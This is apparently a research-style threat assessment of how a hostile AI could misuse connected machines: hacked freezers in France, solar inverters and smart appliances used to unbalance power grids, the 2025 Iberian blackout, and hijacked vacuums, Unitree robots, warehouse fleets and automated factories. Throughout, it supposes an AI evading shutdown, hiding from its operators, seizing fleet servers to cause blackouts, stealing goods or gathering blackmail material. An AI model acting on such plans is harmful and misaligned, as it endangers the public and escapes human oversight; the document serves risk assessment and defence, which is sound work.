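The French case doesn't fit this explanation well. On the night of 11 October 2026, intruders broke into the controls of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 French grocery stores and other food businesses. Some units warmed from −27 °C to more than 50 °C, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema (*Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*). The attack caused at least 15 fires, according to the French government's investigation (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). Some shops threw away all their perishable food (Al-Monitor, *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*, 2026), and sprinklers caused water damage.

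TechRadar puts the food losses in the tens of millions of euros. If the total was €20 million, the average shop lost just under €30,000 of food. That is far less than the cost of a wrecked blast furnace, but the attackers caused these losses at hundreds of businesses in one night.

The attackers needed little knowledge of the process because a freezer's purpose is obvious, and a setting that ruins the food in one shop will ruin it in the next. The attack also came at night, when few people would have been there to notice. The interlocks must have been weak or missing at some shops. A freezer that merely stops cooling warms to about room temperature, so something in the hottest ones was producing heat, and no local safeguard shut it off in time.

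In early November, a second wave of attacks hit refrigeration in at least 11 European countries, including at three sites of France's national blood service. Staff there quickly noticed the rising temperatures and corrected them, and the service reported no serious consequences. The blood would have been much harder to replace than groceries, but an alarm and the staff's response seem to have saved it.

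The French attack suggests that lasting damage is rare mainly when the target is the machine itself, because industrial machinery is sturdy and its designers expected faults. Food, medicines and blood spoil within hours, and the equipment that keeps them cold is often cheap, standardised and unattended overnight. An inventory of dangerous controllers should probably give cold stores more weight than their simple machinery would suggest.

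### Were past attackers restrained?

Others think the effects have been mild because the attackers who could do serious damage have chosen not to, and few attackers act. According to Small Wars Journal, Iran may have meant the July campaign as a warning and held back its best capabilities, or the attacks may have been close to the limit of what it could do.

The best evidence that some intruders are holding back is that they have access they haven't used. A Chinese-linked group that US officials call Volt Typhoon has hidden in American infrastructure networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a conflict, for example over Taiwan. Hammer cites a US government finding from February 2024 that the group had been inside some networks for at least five years. A government with this kind of access has good reasons to wait, because using it would reveal it and might start a war. So we can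 learn almost nothing about whether China could attack American water systems from the fact that it hasn't.

It is harder to tell whether Iran's attacks show the most it could do. Shah argues that the July attacks were opportunistic, relied on very weak defences, and aimed mostly at frightening the public. She also doubts that Iran's leaders ordered them. Iran was at war with the United States and had less reason than China to hold back, which suggests that it was doing roughly what it could. However, France attributes the October sabotage to Shahid Kaveh, a Revolutionary Guard unit that US agencies consider to be the same group as CyberAv3ngers. French investigators cite Farsi text, tools and infrastructure as evidence, though TechRadar reports that Iranian media dismissed the accusation. If the same people carried out both campaigns, they went from locking out water operators to causing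 fires in under three months, and the July attacks were a poor guide to the most they could do.

Mullin testified that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and caused minimal damage, but warned that weak security in critical infrastructure "could have devastating consequences", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

The record is therefore best read as a minimum. Intruders with modest skills can disrupt dozens of small utilities in two days or spoil the stock of hundreds of shops in a night, and better-resourced ones could probably do more. A hostile AI might not fear retaliation as a government does, but it would have reason to stay hidden if its operators could shut it down. It would also need knowledge of particular industrial processes, which most human intruders have lacked. People have begun to use AI in such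 intrusions, including one at a Mexican water utility, but these cases do not establish how much of that knowledge an AI could supply.

None of the attackers used a controller to build, move or repair anything to a plan, because the hardware did not allow it. Restraint can explain only why they did not destroy more.

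## Could many solar inverters and appliances be switched together to bring down a power grid?

A solar inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid. A household model handles about 5 kilowatts, roughly what an electric water heater draws, and no grid depends on any one of them. But the maker can often control hundreds of thousands of inverters through one server, and an intruder who took over that server might switch them all at once. Many car chargers, heaters and air conditioners have the same weakness. Switching enough of these devices together could plausibly cut power to millions of people for hours. Researchers disagree about whether it could black out a whole large grid, and that seems to depend on the grid's automatic protection and its condition that day.

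### How fast the frequency falls

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. Alternating current reverses direction at a steady frequency, 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, which follows the speed of the large spinning generators. When demand exceeds supply, the shortfall is drawn from the energy of the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency. According to European guidelines cited in *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), operators can hardly avoid a blackout once the frequency drops below 47.5 Hz or rises above 51.5 Hz.

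Engineers estimate how fast the frequency starts to change with this formula:

df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

- df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second.
- ΔP is the sudden imbalance, supply minus demand, which is negative in a shortage.
- f₀ is the normal frequency.
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds: the energy stored in the generators' rotation at normal speed, divided by their rated power.
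- S is the total rated power of those generators.

H times S is therefore the stored energy, and the 2 appears because the energy of a spinning object grows with the square of its speed. If a 50 Hz grid with 30 GW of spinning generators and an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses 1 GW of supply, its frequency starts to fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.2 Hz per second. If nothing responded, it would reach 47.5 Hz in about 12 seconds.

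A bigger grid is much harder to disturb. With 440 GW of spinning generators and the same inertia constant, a loss of 3 GW would lower the frequency by only about 0.04 Hz per second. But solar panels have no spinning mass, so they add nothing to the stored energy. On a sunny day, when operators have turned down many conventional power stations, the same loss lowers the frequency faster. An attacker could also switch off the most solar power at those times.

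### Reserves and automatic load shedding

Grid operators keep reserves that respond within seconds to a change in frequency. These reserves must be able to cover a "reference incident", the largest sudden imbalance that operators expect and design for, according to the *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. EU rules set it at 3,000 MW for continental Europe. This figure applies to a surplus as well as a shortage, and operators have historically used it to size their reserves, according to a regulatory document from Italy's energy regulator, ARERA (2025). Operators amended the sizing rule in December 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* (2025), so they may hold a different amount today.

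Three gigawatts is the output of 600,000 household inverters of 5 kW each in full sun. An attacker would need more of them under cloud, and switching them off at night would have no effect.

The figure is a planning number, not the point at which the grid collapses. In 2023 two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time, removing 2.66 GW of generation, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) also analyses imbalances of up to 10% of total demand, or as much as 44 GW.

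If the reserves are not enough, automatic load shedding begins. Relays in substations measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers when it falls too low. *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) gives the settings used in Texas. The relays cut 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25% at 58.3 Hz, but they do not cut off hospitals and other critical customers. If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, after two seconds at 58 Hz and immediately at 57.5 Hz, and the grid blacks out once all of them have disconnected.

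Load shedding works much like an interlock for the whole grid. An intruder on an inverter maker's server cannot switch it off, because the relays that trigger it belong to other companies and take their own measurements. But cutting off customers helps only when there is too little power. When there is too much, the protection is for generators to disconnect, which in Texas they do immediately at 61.8 Hz.

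### Which companies can switch three gigawatts?

The best public estimate comes from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's trade association. Europe had about 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, 65% of it on roofs. Nobody publishes how much of this capacity runs through each maker's inverters, so DNV used shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023 instead. Huawei shipped 114 GW, Sungrow 54 GW, SMA 30 GW and SolarEdge 25 GW.

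DNV then assumed that each maker can control or update 70% of what it has sold, and concluded that seven makers could each manipulate more than 10 GW and 13 makers more than 5 GW. Applying the 70% to the report's own shipment figures gives six and 12, which barely changes the result. On this assumption, Huawei could manipulate about 80 GW. In full sun, less than 4% of that would equal the reference incident.

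The 70% is a guess, and some of the shipped inverters may have been scrapped or never put into service. DNV also assumed that anyone with remote access to an installation can start and stop the inverter, change its settings and replace its software. It based this on its inspections of solar sites, where it often found weak passwords and little separation between users. Even if the estimate is too high by half, several companies would still be far above 3 GW.

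Like manufacturers, large installers, maintenance contractors and aggregators (companies that pool and sell the output of many small systems) may have access to enough capacity to affect the grid. DNV considers manufacturers the greatest risk because they typically have full access to everything they have sold.

Household inverters have few local safeguards. No staff watch them as they would a waterworks, and an owner may not notice for days that one has stopped. The owner can easily switch an inverter off by hand, but may not be able to make it run if an intruder has changed its software. Repairing hundreds of thousands of inverters with damaged software could require a visit to each house.

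European law mostly treats these devices as consumer electronics. The strict rules for critical infrastructure apply to grid companies and large power plants, and most rooftop systems are too small to qualify. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will set security requirements for all digital products from December 2027, but when DNV wrote, inverters were in the default category, which needs no outside audit. SolarPower Europe, a solar association, wants the EU to stop companies outside trusted jurisdictions from controlling large numbers of inverters, including through software updates. European makers would gain from such a rule, but the association has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of solar power. Lithuania is exploring a similar rule that would require high-risk makers to leave remote maintenance to third parties. In May 2025 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission,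 in *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid* (2025), why it treats Huawei as a risky supplier of 5G equipment but has not acted on inverters.

DNV's claim that 3 GW would be enough to matter is harder to judge. DNV warns in its summary that a targeted compromise of that size could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid, but in its chapter on the simulations it calls the grid quite resilient to sudden losses of generation. Both can be true because DNV is mainly worried about voltage. Inverters can raise or lower the voltage around them as well as supply power, and a sudden change in many of them could cause swings that make nearby generators and lines disconnect. Voltage varies from place to place, while frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, so a few gigawatts in one region could have a larger effect than the same amount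 spread over a continent. DNV left the detailed results out of the public version, and it says it is unclear how far and how quickly existing controls would counteract the swings.

### Could hacked air conditioners cause a blackout?

The published dispute is about appliances, which an attacker would use to change demand instead of supply. Soltan and colleagues imagined a botnet (a large set of hacked devices under one attacker's control) of air conditioners drawing 1 kW each or water heaters drawing 5 kW each. The attacker would turn them all on or off together. The grid operator would see only the change in total demand and could not tell which homes caused it.

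They tested this on two kinds of model. To study frequency, they used a standard teaching model of the western US grid, with three generators and 315 MW of demand. When demand rose by 30%, which would take about 90,000 air conditioners, every generator disconnected in under ten seconds. To study overloaded power lines, they used data from the real Polish grid. At the summer peak of 2008, a 1% increase in demand overloaded some lines. Those lines disconnected, and their power moved to other lines and overloaded them too, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand had lost power. This attack would need about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 Polish households.

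Even in this study, the result depended heavily on the state of the grid. The same 1% increase, applied to Polish data from 2004, made one line fail and left nobody without power, perhaps because fewer lines were carrying heavy loads. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled load shedding and similar controls, so their cascades may be the worst case.

Huang and colleagues added the missing protection. They used a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and about 82 GW of demand. Its operator did not let them name it. Their simulation tracked the frequency at each bus over the first seconds, calculated the flows on the lines once the grid had settled, worked out which protective device would act next, and repeated these steps until nothing more disconnected.

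| Study | Grid | Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Small teaching model | +30% | 90,000 | All generators disconnected |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +1% | about 180,000 | One line failed, no outage |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +10% | about 1.8 million | 46% of demand lost power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 | +1% | 210,000 | 86% of demand lost power |
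| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +1% | 822,000 | No protection needed |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +10% | over 8 million | 5% of demand cut off |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +30% | about 24 million | Up to 25% of demand cut off, grid split into islands |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | −30% | about 24 million | 25% of generation disconnected |

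The two studies used different grids, so the table alone does not show that protection explains the difference. A smaller test by Huang and colleagues, which raised demand by 15% on the same small teaching model, is more convincing. All three generators disconnected when there was no load shedding, but with it the relays cut 15% of demand, the frequency recovered and every generator kept running.

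Huang and colleagues also argue that the Polish result, in which 1% more demand could bring down the modelled grid, is implausible. Operators must run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single large component. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units stop together, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 MW. The modelled Polish grid therefore probably did not meet this standard. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They point out that extra demand everywhere sends power along different lines from the loss of one generator, so a grid that survives losing a generator may not survive the extra demand. Huang and colleagues reply that a 1% rise spread evenly over the grid should raise the flow on most lines by no more than about 1%.

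Huang and colleagues have the better case on a 1% attack, at least for a well-run grid. They are also right that an overloaded line usually sags for a while before anything disconnects it, whereas the earlier study treated it as disconnected immediately. But some of their assumptions are optimistic. Their line protection acts only when the current reaches twice the line's limit, and a sagging line can touch a tree and short-circuit before then. They also assume that every relay works as intended, although they acknowledge that misconfigured relays have contributed to real blackouts.

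One of the results was also closer to failure than the conclusion suggests. When the simulated attacker raised demand and then cut it by almost twice as much, the frequency settled at 61.7 Hz. Generators disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz and after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz, so operators would have had at most 30 seconds to bring the frequency down.

An attack could do harm even without blacking out the whole grid. In the 30% case, the relays might cut off as much as 20 GW of demand, leaving millions of people without power, and the remaining islands would be more vulnerable to the next fault.

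Getting control of enough devices is probably harder than the physics in either study. Mirai, the best-known botnet of household devices, had about 600,000, including cameras and routers that use little power. A 10% attack on Huang and colleagues' grid would take more than 13 times as many devices, all of them air conditioners on the same grid. Breaking into them one by one seems hopeless, but controlling the servers that a few thermostat makers use to manage their devices might be enough. Soltan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 17.5 million North American homes had smart thermostats, and that these could control 35 GW if each ran two air conditioners. The estimate is old, the homes are spread over several separate grids, and many of the air conditioners would already be running on a hot afternoon.

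### Attackers and operators who plan ahead

Later work has improved both the defence and the attack. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2019) proposed ways to set generators in advance so that a sudden change in demand overloads no lines, or so that operators can clear the overloads quickly. Route Fifty (2019) described one such defence, which raised operating costs by about 6% in a test model and let the grid withstand a 9% jump in demand. That is a lot to spend on preventing a kind of attack that has never happened. The article also cites an official at a US government energy laboratory who thought such attacks were unlikely at the time but would become more likely.

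Huang and colleagues assumed a crude attacker who changes demand evenly across the grid. *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022) challenges the conclusion that existing protection is enough, arguing that an intelligent attacker who knows the grid and its current state can launch more sophisticated attacks. A hostile AI might be better than a typical criminal at modelling a grid, but it would still need good data. Some operators publish live demand and the flows on major lines, but to get a detailed model, Huang and colleagues had to work with their grid's operator and promise to keep the model secret.

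### How the Iberian grid collapsed in 2025

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The blackout shows how quickly a large modern grid can fail when the problem is voltage rather than frequency. It was an accident, though, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:19 the Iberian grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected at 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the loss in Granada.

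Many generators help to hold the voltage down, so when some disconnected because the voltage was too high, it rose further and others followed. Many Spanish wind and solar plants did not respond to the rise because their effect on the voltage was set in fixed proportion to the power they produced. Some conventional power stations did less to hold the voltage down than the rules required. Staff had to manually connect the equipment that lowers voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was in use. According to data from one inverter company, small rooftop solar units also disconnected, and ENTSO-E counts their loss among the factors that made things worse.

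Load shedding, which is meant for a shortage of power, started in both countries as designed but could not stop the collapse. When voltage is too high, cutting off customers can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

The blackout weakens the more reassuring findings about appliance attacks. The voltage protection in Huang and colleagues' simulation disconnected generators only when the voltage was 30% above normal. Spain lets its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, about 9% above normal, and ENTSO-E found little margin between that limit and the voltage at which generators disconnect. A simulation with Spanish settings might have given a worse result. The three disconnections also totaled only about 2 GW, less than the loss for which continental Europe plans. An attacker with 2 GW could not count on repeating the blackout, because the grid was already in an unusual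 state that day. Power oscillations had occurred shortly before, and the steps operators took to calm them had raised the voltage. But an attacker who controlled inverters for months could wait for similar conditions.

### How long would the power stay off?

Portugal's transmission grid was running again at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at 04:00, about 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Some of the first attempts to start power stations without outside electricity failed. Operators still restored about 31.5 GW of demand, by Digital Substation's figures for the two countries, in well under a day, because protection systems had disconnected most equipment before it was damaged.

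Recovery could take longer if an attacker still controlled the devices. Operators restart a grid in small islands, which have little inertia, and then join them together. Using their small model, Soltan and colleagues found that an extra 10–20% of demand at the wrong moment could black out the islands again. An attacker would need only a third to two thirds as many devices as for the original blackout. But operators could restore areas one at a time to find where demand was abnormal, and makers or internet providers could cut the devices off from the attacker. None of the simulations includes these responses.

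Real attacks on solar equipment have so far been much milder. The Polish wind and solar plants that intruders attacked in December 2025 kept generating. An AI that caused a blackout might lose its own electricity and have to wait for human crews to restore it.

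## What can factory, warehouse and household robots be made to do from a distance?

Pumps, freezers and solar inverters each do one job, but robots carry, join and shape things, and new software can change what they do. They are therefore the first machines in this inventory that an intruder might direct to do physical work. But nearly all of them work in places people have fitted out for them, on materials people bring. An intruder could stop most robots, crash some and make others ruin goods. A few could make something useful, but only if it were close to what their owner had already set them up to make.

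### How many robots are there?

The best figures are for industrial robots, most of which are programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts in factories. About 5 million were working in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. The federation estimates the 5 million by adding up past installations and assuming that each robot works for about 12 years, so the real number could easily be 10% higher or lower.

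Warehouse robots are harder to count because operators rarely publish the size of their fleets. Amazon, which probably has the largest, said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots working at more than 300 sites. That is an average of about 3,300 per site, if all of them are still in use.

Household robots are by far the most numerous. Makers sold around 20 million robot vacuum cleaners in 2024. If they last four years on average, around 70 or 80 million are in use.

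Humanoid robots are still rare. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the Bulgarian news site Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), and some of those only collected data for training AI models. Carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten each. Bank of America forecasts about 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The forecast may include kinds of buyer that the 7,000 figure excludes, but it still implies very fast growth. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid needs almost entirely new parts for which no supply chain exists. The large fleets of general-purpose robots that worry Vermeer and colleagues mostly don't exist yet.

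### How an industrial arm takes commands

A technician programs an arm by moving it to each position in turn, usually with a handheld control called a teach pendant, and saving the positions. A PLC then starts the arm each time a part arrives, and the arm repeats the same movements. Engineers call the arm and the equipment around it a cell. The equipment includes a tool, such as a welding gun or a gripper shaped for one part, and a fixture that holds the part still.

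An intruder who reached a robot arm's controller could stop the arm or change its program. The arm might then swing into its fixture and bend the tool, which could stop a production line until someone fitted a new tool. A smaller change might go unnoticed for longer. In 2017, researchers from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the security company Trend Micro took over an ABB arm in a laboratory and made it stray slightly from its programmed path. In a car plant, an error like that could put welds in the wrong place on every car until an inspector caught it.

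Getting the arm to make something else is much harder. A welding arm cannot pick anything up, and a gripper shaped for a car door will probably not hold a gearbox. Someone would have to change the tool, build a new fixture and bring different parts.

The cell also protects people quite well. A fence surrounds a typical fast arm, and opening the gate breaks a safety circuit that stops the arm. A technician working inside the fence turns a key to select manual mode, in which the arm moves slowly and only while the technician holds down a switch on the pendant. These safeguards are interlocks in the sense used earlier if they run on separate hardware or software. Some newer arms work beside people without a fence and rely instead on limits to their force and speed, so it matters more whether an intruder can change those limits.

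Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many of the 5 million arms an outsider could reach. Like most PLCs, most arms are probably on a plant's internal network. But makers sell remote monitoring services, and some of these may let an outsider reach many customers' arms at once.

### How a humanoid takes commands

A humanoid robot has no fixture to hold its work still, so a program of stored positions is of little use. Instead, it runs a neural network trained on human demonstrations and simulations. The neural network takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs joint movements. The software that keeps the robot balanced runs on the robot itself, because even a short connection delay could make it fall.

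Many humanoids also have a teleoperator, a person elsewhere who takes over when the software gets stuck. The company 1X sells a household humanoid that it claims can clean dishes, though often with some human help, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. The maker has already built a way to see through the robot's cameras and move its arms from another building, so a hijacker would only need to break into that system.

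How much the intruder could then do depends on how dexterous the robot's hands are. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, quotes Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum maker iRobot, who thinks today's humanoids "will not learn how to be dexterous" despite the billions investors are spending. Lichtenberg adds that it is unclear whether this applies to a robot under remote control. It probably does to some extent, because Brooks's argument is largely about touch, and a remote operator who cannot feel what the robot is holding has much the same problem. Still, a person can already use a clumsy humanoid to open a door, press a switch or carry a light box, and a hijacker could presumably do the same.

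### A warehouse under hostile command

Warehouse robots receive commands from a fleet server. Suppose a hostile AI takes over the server of a warehouse with 3,000 robots and a common layout.

The goods sit on free-standing shelves in a fenced area that people normally stay out of. Low, wheeled robots drive under the shelves, lift them and carry them to stations at the edge. At each station, a worker takes the item shown on a screen off the shelf. Other workers refill the shelves, pack orders and load trucks. The robots find their way by reading coded markers on the floor. The server gives each robot a route and keeps the squares ahead of it clear so that robots don't collide.

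| Hostile command | What the robots could do | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt, so that orders stop leaving the building | Staff can walk in and fetch some goods by hand |
| Crowd into one aisle | Block each other and the shelves behind them | Obstacle sensors prevent most collisions, and staff can move the robots apart |
| Scramble the shelves | Leave every shelf in the wrong place | Each shelf has its own code, so the robots can find it again later |
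| Ram a shelf or a person | Strike with a heavy load at walking pace | Fence, obstacle sensors and emergency stops |
| Leave the building | Drive until the floor markers run out | Small wheels that need a smooth, flat floor |
| Bring chosen goods to a station | Deliver the right shelf | A worker has to pick, pack and load |

The collisions would be dangerous to people but not to the building. A robot and a full shelf might weigh 700 kg together and move at 1.5 metres a second. Their kinetic energy would be about 790 joules, roughly that of a 1.3-tonne car rolling at 4 km/h. That is enough to crush someone against a wall or topple a shelf, but it would hardly mark a concrete pillar.

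Whether a robot would hit someone depends on where its safeguards run. In many designs, the obstacle sensors report to a safety controller on the robot, which cuts power to the motors when they detect an obstacle, regardless of the server's commands. If the robot's ordinary software checks for obstacles instead, a malicious over-the-air update could remove that check.

Whether an intruder can defeat the emergency stop depends on its design. A button on the robot can cut its motor power directly, but a button on the wall has to reach 3,000 moving machines by radio. In a good design, separate safety equipment continuously sends each robot an "all clear" signal, and the robot stops when the signal ends. Pressing the button ends the signal, and an intruder who jammed the radio would also stop the robots. If the button instead relies on the fleet server to send a stop message, an intruder who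 controls the server could prevent the message from being sent. Staff could still switch off the wireless network, and most robots would stop soon afterward because they would no longer receive routes. Cutting the building's electricity would also work if it took the network down, although the robots run on batteries.

Fire is probably the most serious risk to the building. The British online grocer Ocado lost a warehouse in Andover in 2019 after an electrical fault at a charging point set a robot alight. In 2021, three robots collided at its Erith warehouse and started another fire, which damaged only a small part of the site. Ocado's robots run close together on top of a dense grid of crates, so collisions may be more dangerous there than in a warehouse where robots drive on the floor. Both fires were accidents, but an intruder who controlled the robots' routes might be able to cause a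 similar collision on purpose.

An intruder might cause the longest disruption by corrupting a warehouse's inventory database and its backups, without using the robots at all. Many large warehouses put new stock on whichever shelf has room, and only the database records where each item is. Without it, workers would have to scan the shelves item by item, which would be a much bigger problem than scrambled shelves.

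Only the last row of the table describes directed physical work, and people do most of it. A worker at a station cannot tell whether the item on the screen is for a customer or an intruder, so an AI could have goods packed and sent to an address it chose, at least until someone noticed the missing stock. This would be theft, but it would not give the AI a new ability, because anyone with a bank card can have the same goods delivered.

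### Reaching thousands of household robots at once

Researchers have reached very large numbers of household robots through the manufacturers' servers, but nobody appears to have documented a hostile takeover of a whole warehouse fleet.

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his new DJI vacuum cleaner communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could drive it with a game controller. When he connected with his own vacuum's credentials, the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. A reporter watched his laptop list 6,700 devices in nine minutes and produce an accurate floor plan of a colleague's home in another country, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026). Some accounts put the total at over 10,000 robots, but The Verge explains that this includes DJI's portable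 power stations, which use the same servers.

The evidence that Azdoufal could move the robots is weaker than the evidence that he could spy through them. He says he could drive other people's vacuums and that he tested this with a friend, but by the time of the demonstration, DJI had blocked outsiders from driving the vacuums or using their cameras and microphones. DJI acknowledges a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video and says that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices. About half an hour before the demonstration showed otherwise, DJI told The Verge that it had fixed the problem, so its assurances deserve some caution. By the next morning, Azdoufal had lost access to every robot, including his own.

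A flaw in SharkNinja vacuums may have affected many more homes. Credentials from one vacuum could authorise commands to others, because the servers checked that a device was genuine but not which devices it was allowed to control. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that a researcher who uses the name tokay0 saw over 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours in just one of the company's cloud regions. About 674,000 of the devices gave a response connected with the command feature.

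The 674,000 figure is an estimate of how many robots might have obeyed commands. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that the researcher watched the devices' messages but did not break into them individually. It also found no public evidence of attacks on customers. The researcher told SharkNinja about the flaw in March, and Rogerson dates the fix to 20 July, so for about four months anyone else who found the flaw might have been able to use it.

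In both cases, the makers could fix the main problem centrally, without visiting any homes. This partly offsets the danger of fleet servers. An intruder who takes over a fleet server can control thousands of machines, but the maker can use the same server to take them all back, provided that the maker still controls it and the intruder has not replaced the software on the machines.

An attacker with full control of a robot vacuum can do little physical harm. In 2024, hackers took over some Ecovacs vacuums and used them to spy on their owners, shout slurs and harass dogs, according to PC Gamer's *Guy accidentally takes command of 7,000 robots*. Switching 674,000 vacuum chargers at once would hardly disturb a power grid either. At about 50 watts each, they would draw 34 MW, or roughly 1% of the 3 GW imbalance that continental Europe plans for. The vacuums' cameras, microphones and maps would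 be more useful to a hostile AI than their wheels, for example to find out when someone is home or to collect blackmail material.

### The flaws in Unitree's robots

Robots from the Chinese company Unitree can do more than a robot vacuum. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of two of Unitree's four-legged models and two of its humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The attacker had to be within Bluetooth range, but a hijacked robot could then take over other Unitree robots near it, which could take over more, without anyone's help. The entry in Spain's national vulnerability database, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, rates the flaw as high severity, 7.3 out of 10.

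Unitree acknowledged the problems nine days after the disclosure and promised updates, according to *Researchers expose UniPwn flaws letting hackers seize Unitree robots and spread infections*, from the news digest Particle News. By September 2026, the Bluetooth newsletter Novel Bits was describing another attack, by Olivier Laflamme, that takes over any of Unitree's G1 humanoids within range and can also spread from robot to robot.

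The infection probably wouldn't spread far, because Bluetooth usually reaches some tens of metres and only a few thousand humanoids are in professional use worldwide. It could spread through a laboratory, a showroom or a maker's warehouse, but it would stop where the next robot was out of range, unless owners moved infected robots between sites. An AI with only network access would also need a hijacked Bluetooth device near the first robot, such as a laptop or phone.

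Going through Unitree's own servers would avoid that problem. The G1 reports its condition to servers in China every five minutes, and one of its programs handles over-the-air updates and receives commands, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). Regular status reports are common in connected products, but the channel for updates and commands suggests that the G1, like the vacuums, has a fleet server. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that an older four-legged model, the Go1, had a backdoor-like feature that allowed remote surveillance without a login.

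A hijacked G1 could do only light physical work. By Unitree's specifications, it weighs about 35 kg, runs for around two hours on a battery and can lift only 2 or 3 kg with each arm. It could knock things over, press buttons or carry a small object across a room, but someone would have to change or recharge its battery to keep it running.

The G1's onboard computer may be more useful to an attacker than its arms. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that an AI agent running on a G1 could move from gathering information to preparing cyberattacks, for example on the maker's own servers. A robot on an office or factory network might therefore help an intruder reach other machines in the building. The researchers also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, which suggests that other makers' robots may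 be no harder to break into.

### Factories that run with the lights off

Highly automated factories are the most likely to give a hostile AI productive capacity, because they already turn materials into finished goods with few workers. Manufacturers call a plant "lights-out" if it can run for long periods with nobody there. According to an often-repeated account from 2003, robots at a plant owned by the Japanese robot maker FANUC built about 50 new robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days, long enough to build about 1,500.

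Such plants are exceptional. South Korea has more industrial robots relative to its workforce than any other country, but in 2023 it had only about one for every ten manufacturing workers. In a car plant, robots do nearly all the welding of the body, where stiff metal panels arrive in the same position every time. Final assembly is harder to automate and is still done mostly by people, because cables, seals and carpets bend and never lie in quite the same place twice. Tesla tried to automate much more of this work for its Model 3, but Musk admitted in 2018 that the company had automated too much.

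People also do a lot of work in a lights-out plant, much of it before the machines run unattended. They design the product, choose the tools, build the fixtures and test the first pieces. They bring in materials and take away finished goods. When a tool wears out, a part jams or a sensor fails, a machine may be able to switch to a spare or skip the job, but a technician eventually has to fix the problem.

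A small machining cell shows how much physical work an intruder might direct in such a plant. The cell has a computer-controlled milling machine, which cuts metal to any shape within its reach, and a robot that loads it from 40 pallets. Staff clamp a block of metal to each pallet before they go home. If each part takes half an hour, the cell can run unattended for 20 hours. By replacing the cutting program, an intruder could make up to 40 parts of a different design, as long as the blocks were large enough and made of a suitable metal, and the right cutters were in the machine.

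But the finished parts would stay on the pallets until someone unloaded them, and the staff would see at once that they were the wrong parts. To get them packed and shipped, the intruder would have to give people a reason, such as a forged order. Placing a real order would be easier, because online machining services will make and ship a part for any customer who sends a drawing and payment. For an AI with money, hijacking a factory makes sense mainly for parts that a supplier would refuse to make, or for more work than it could afford to buy.

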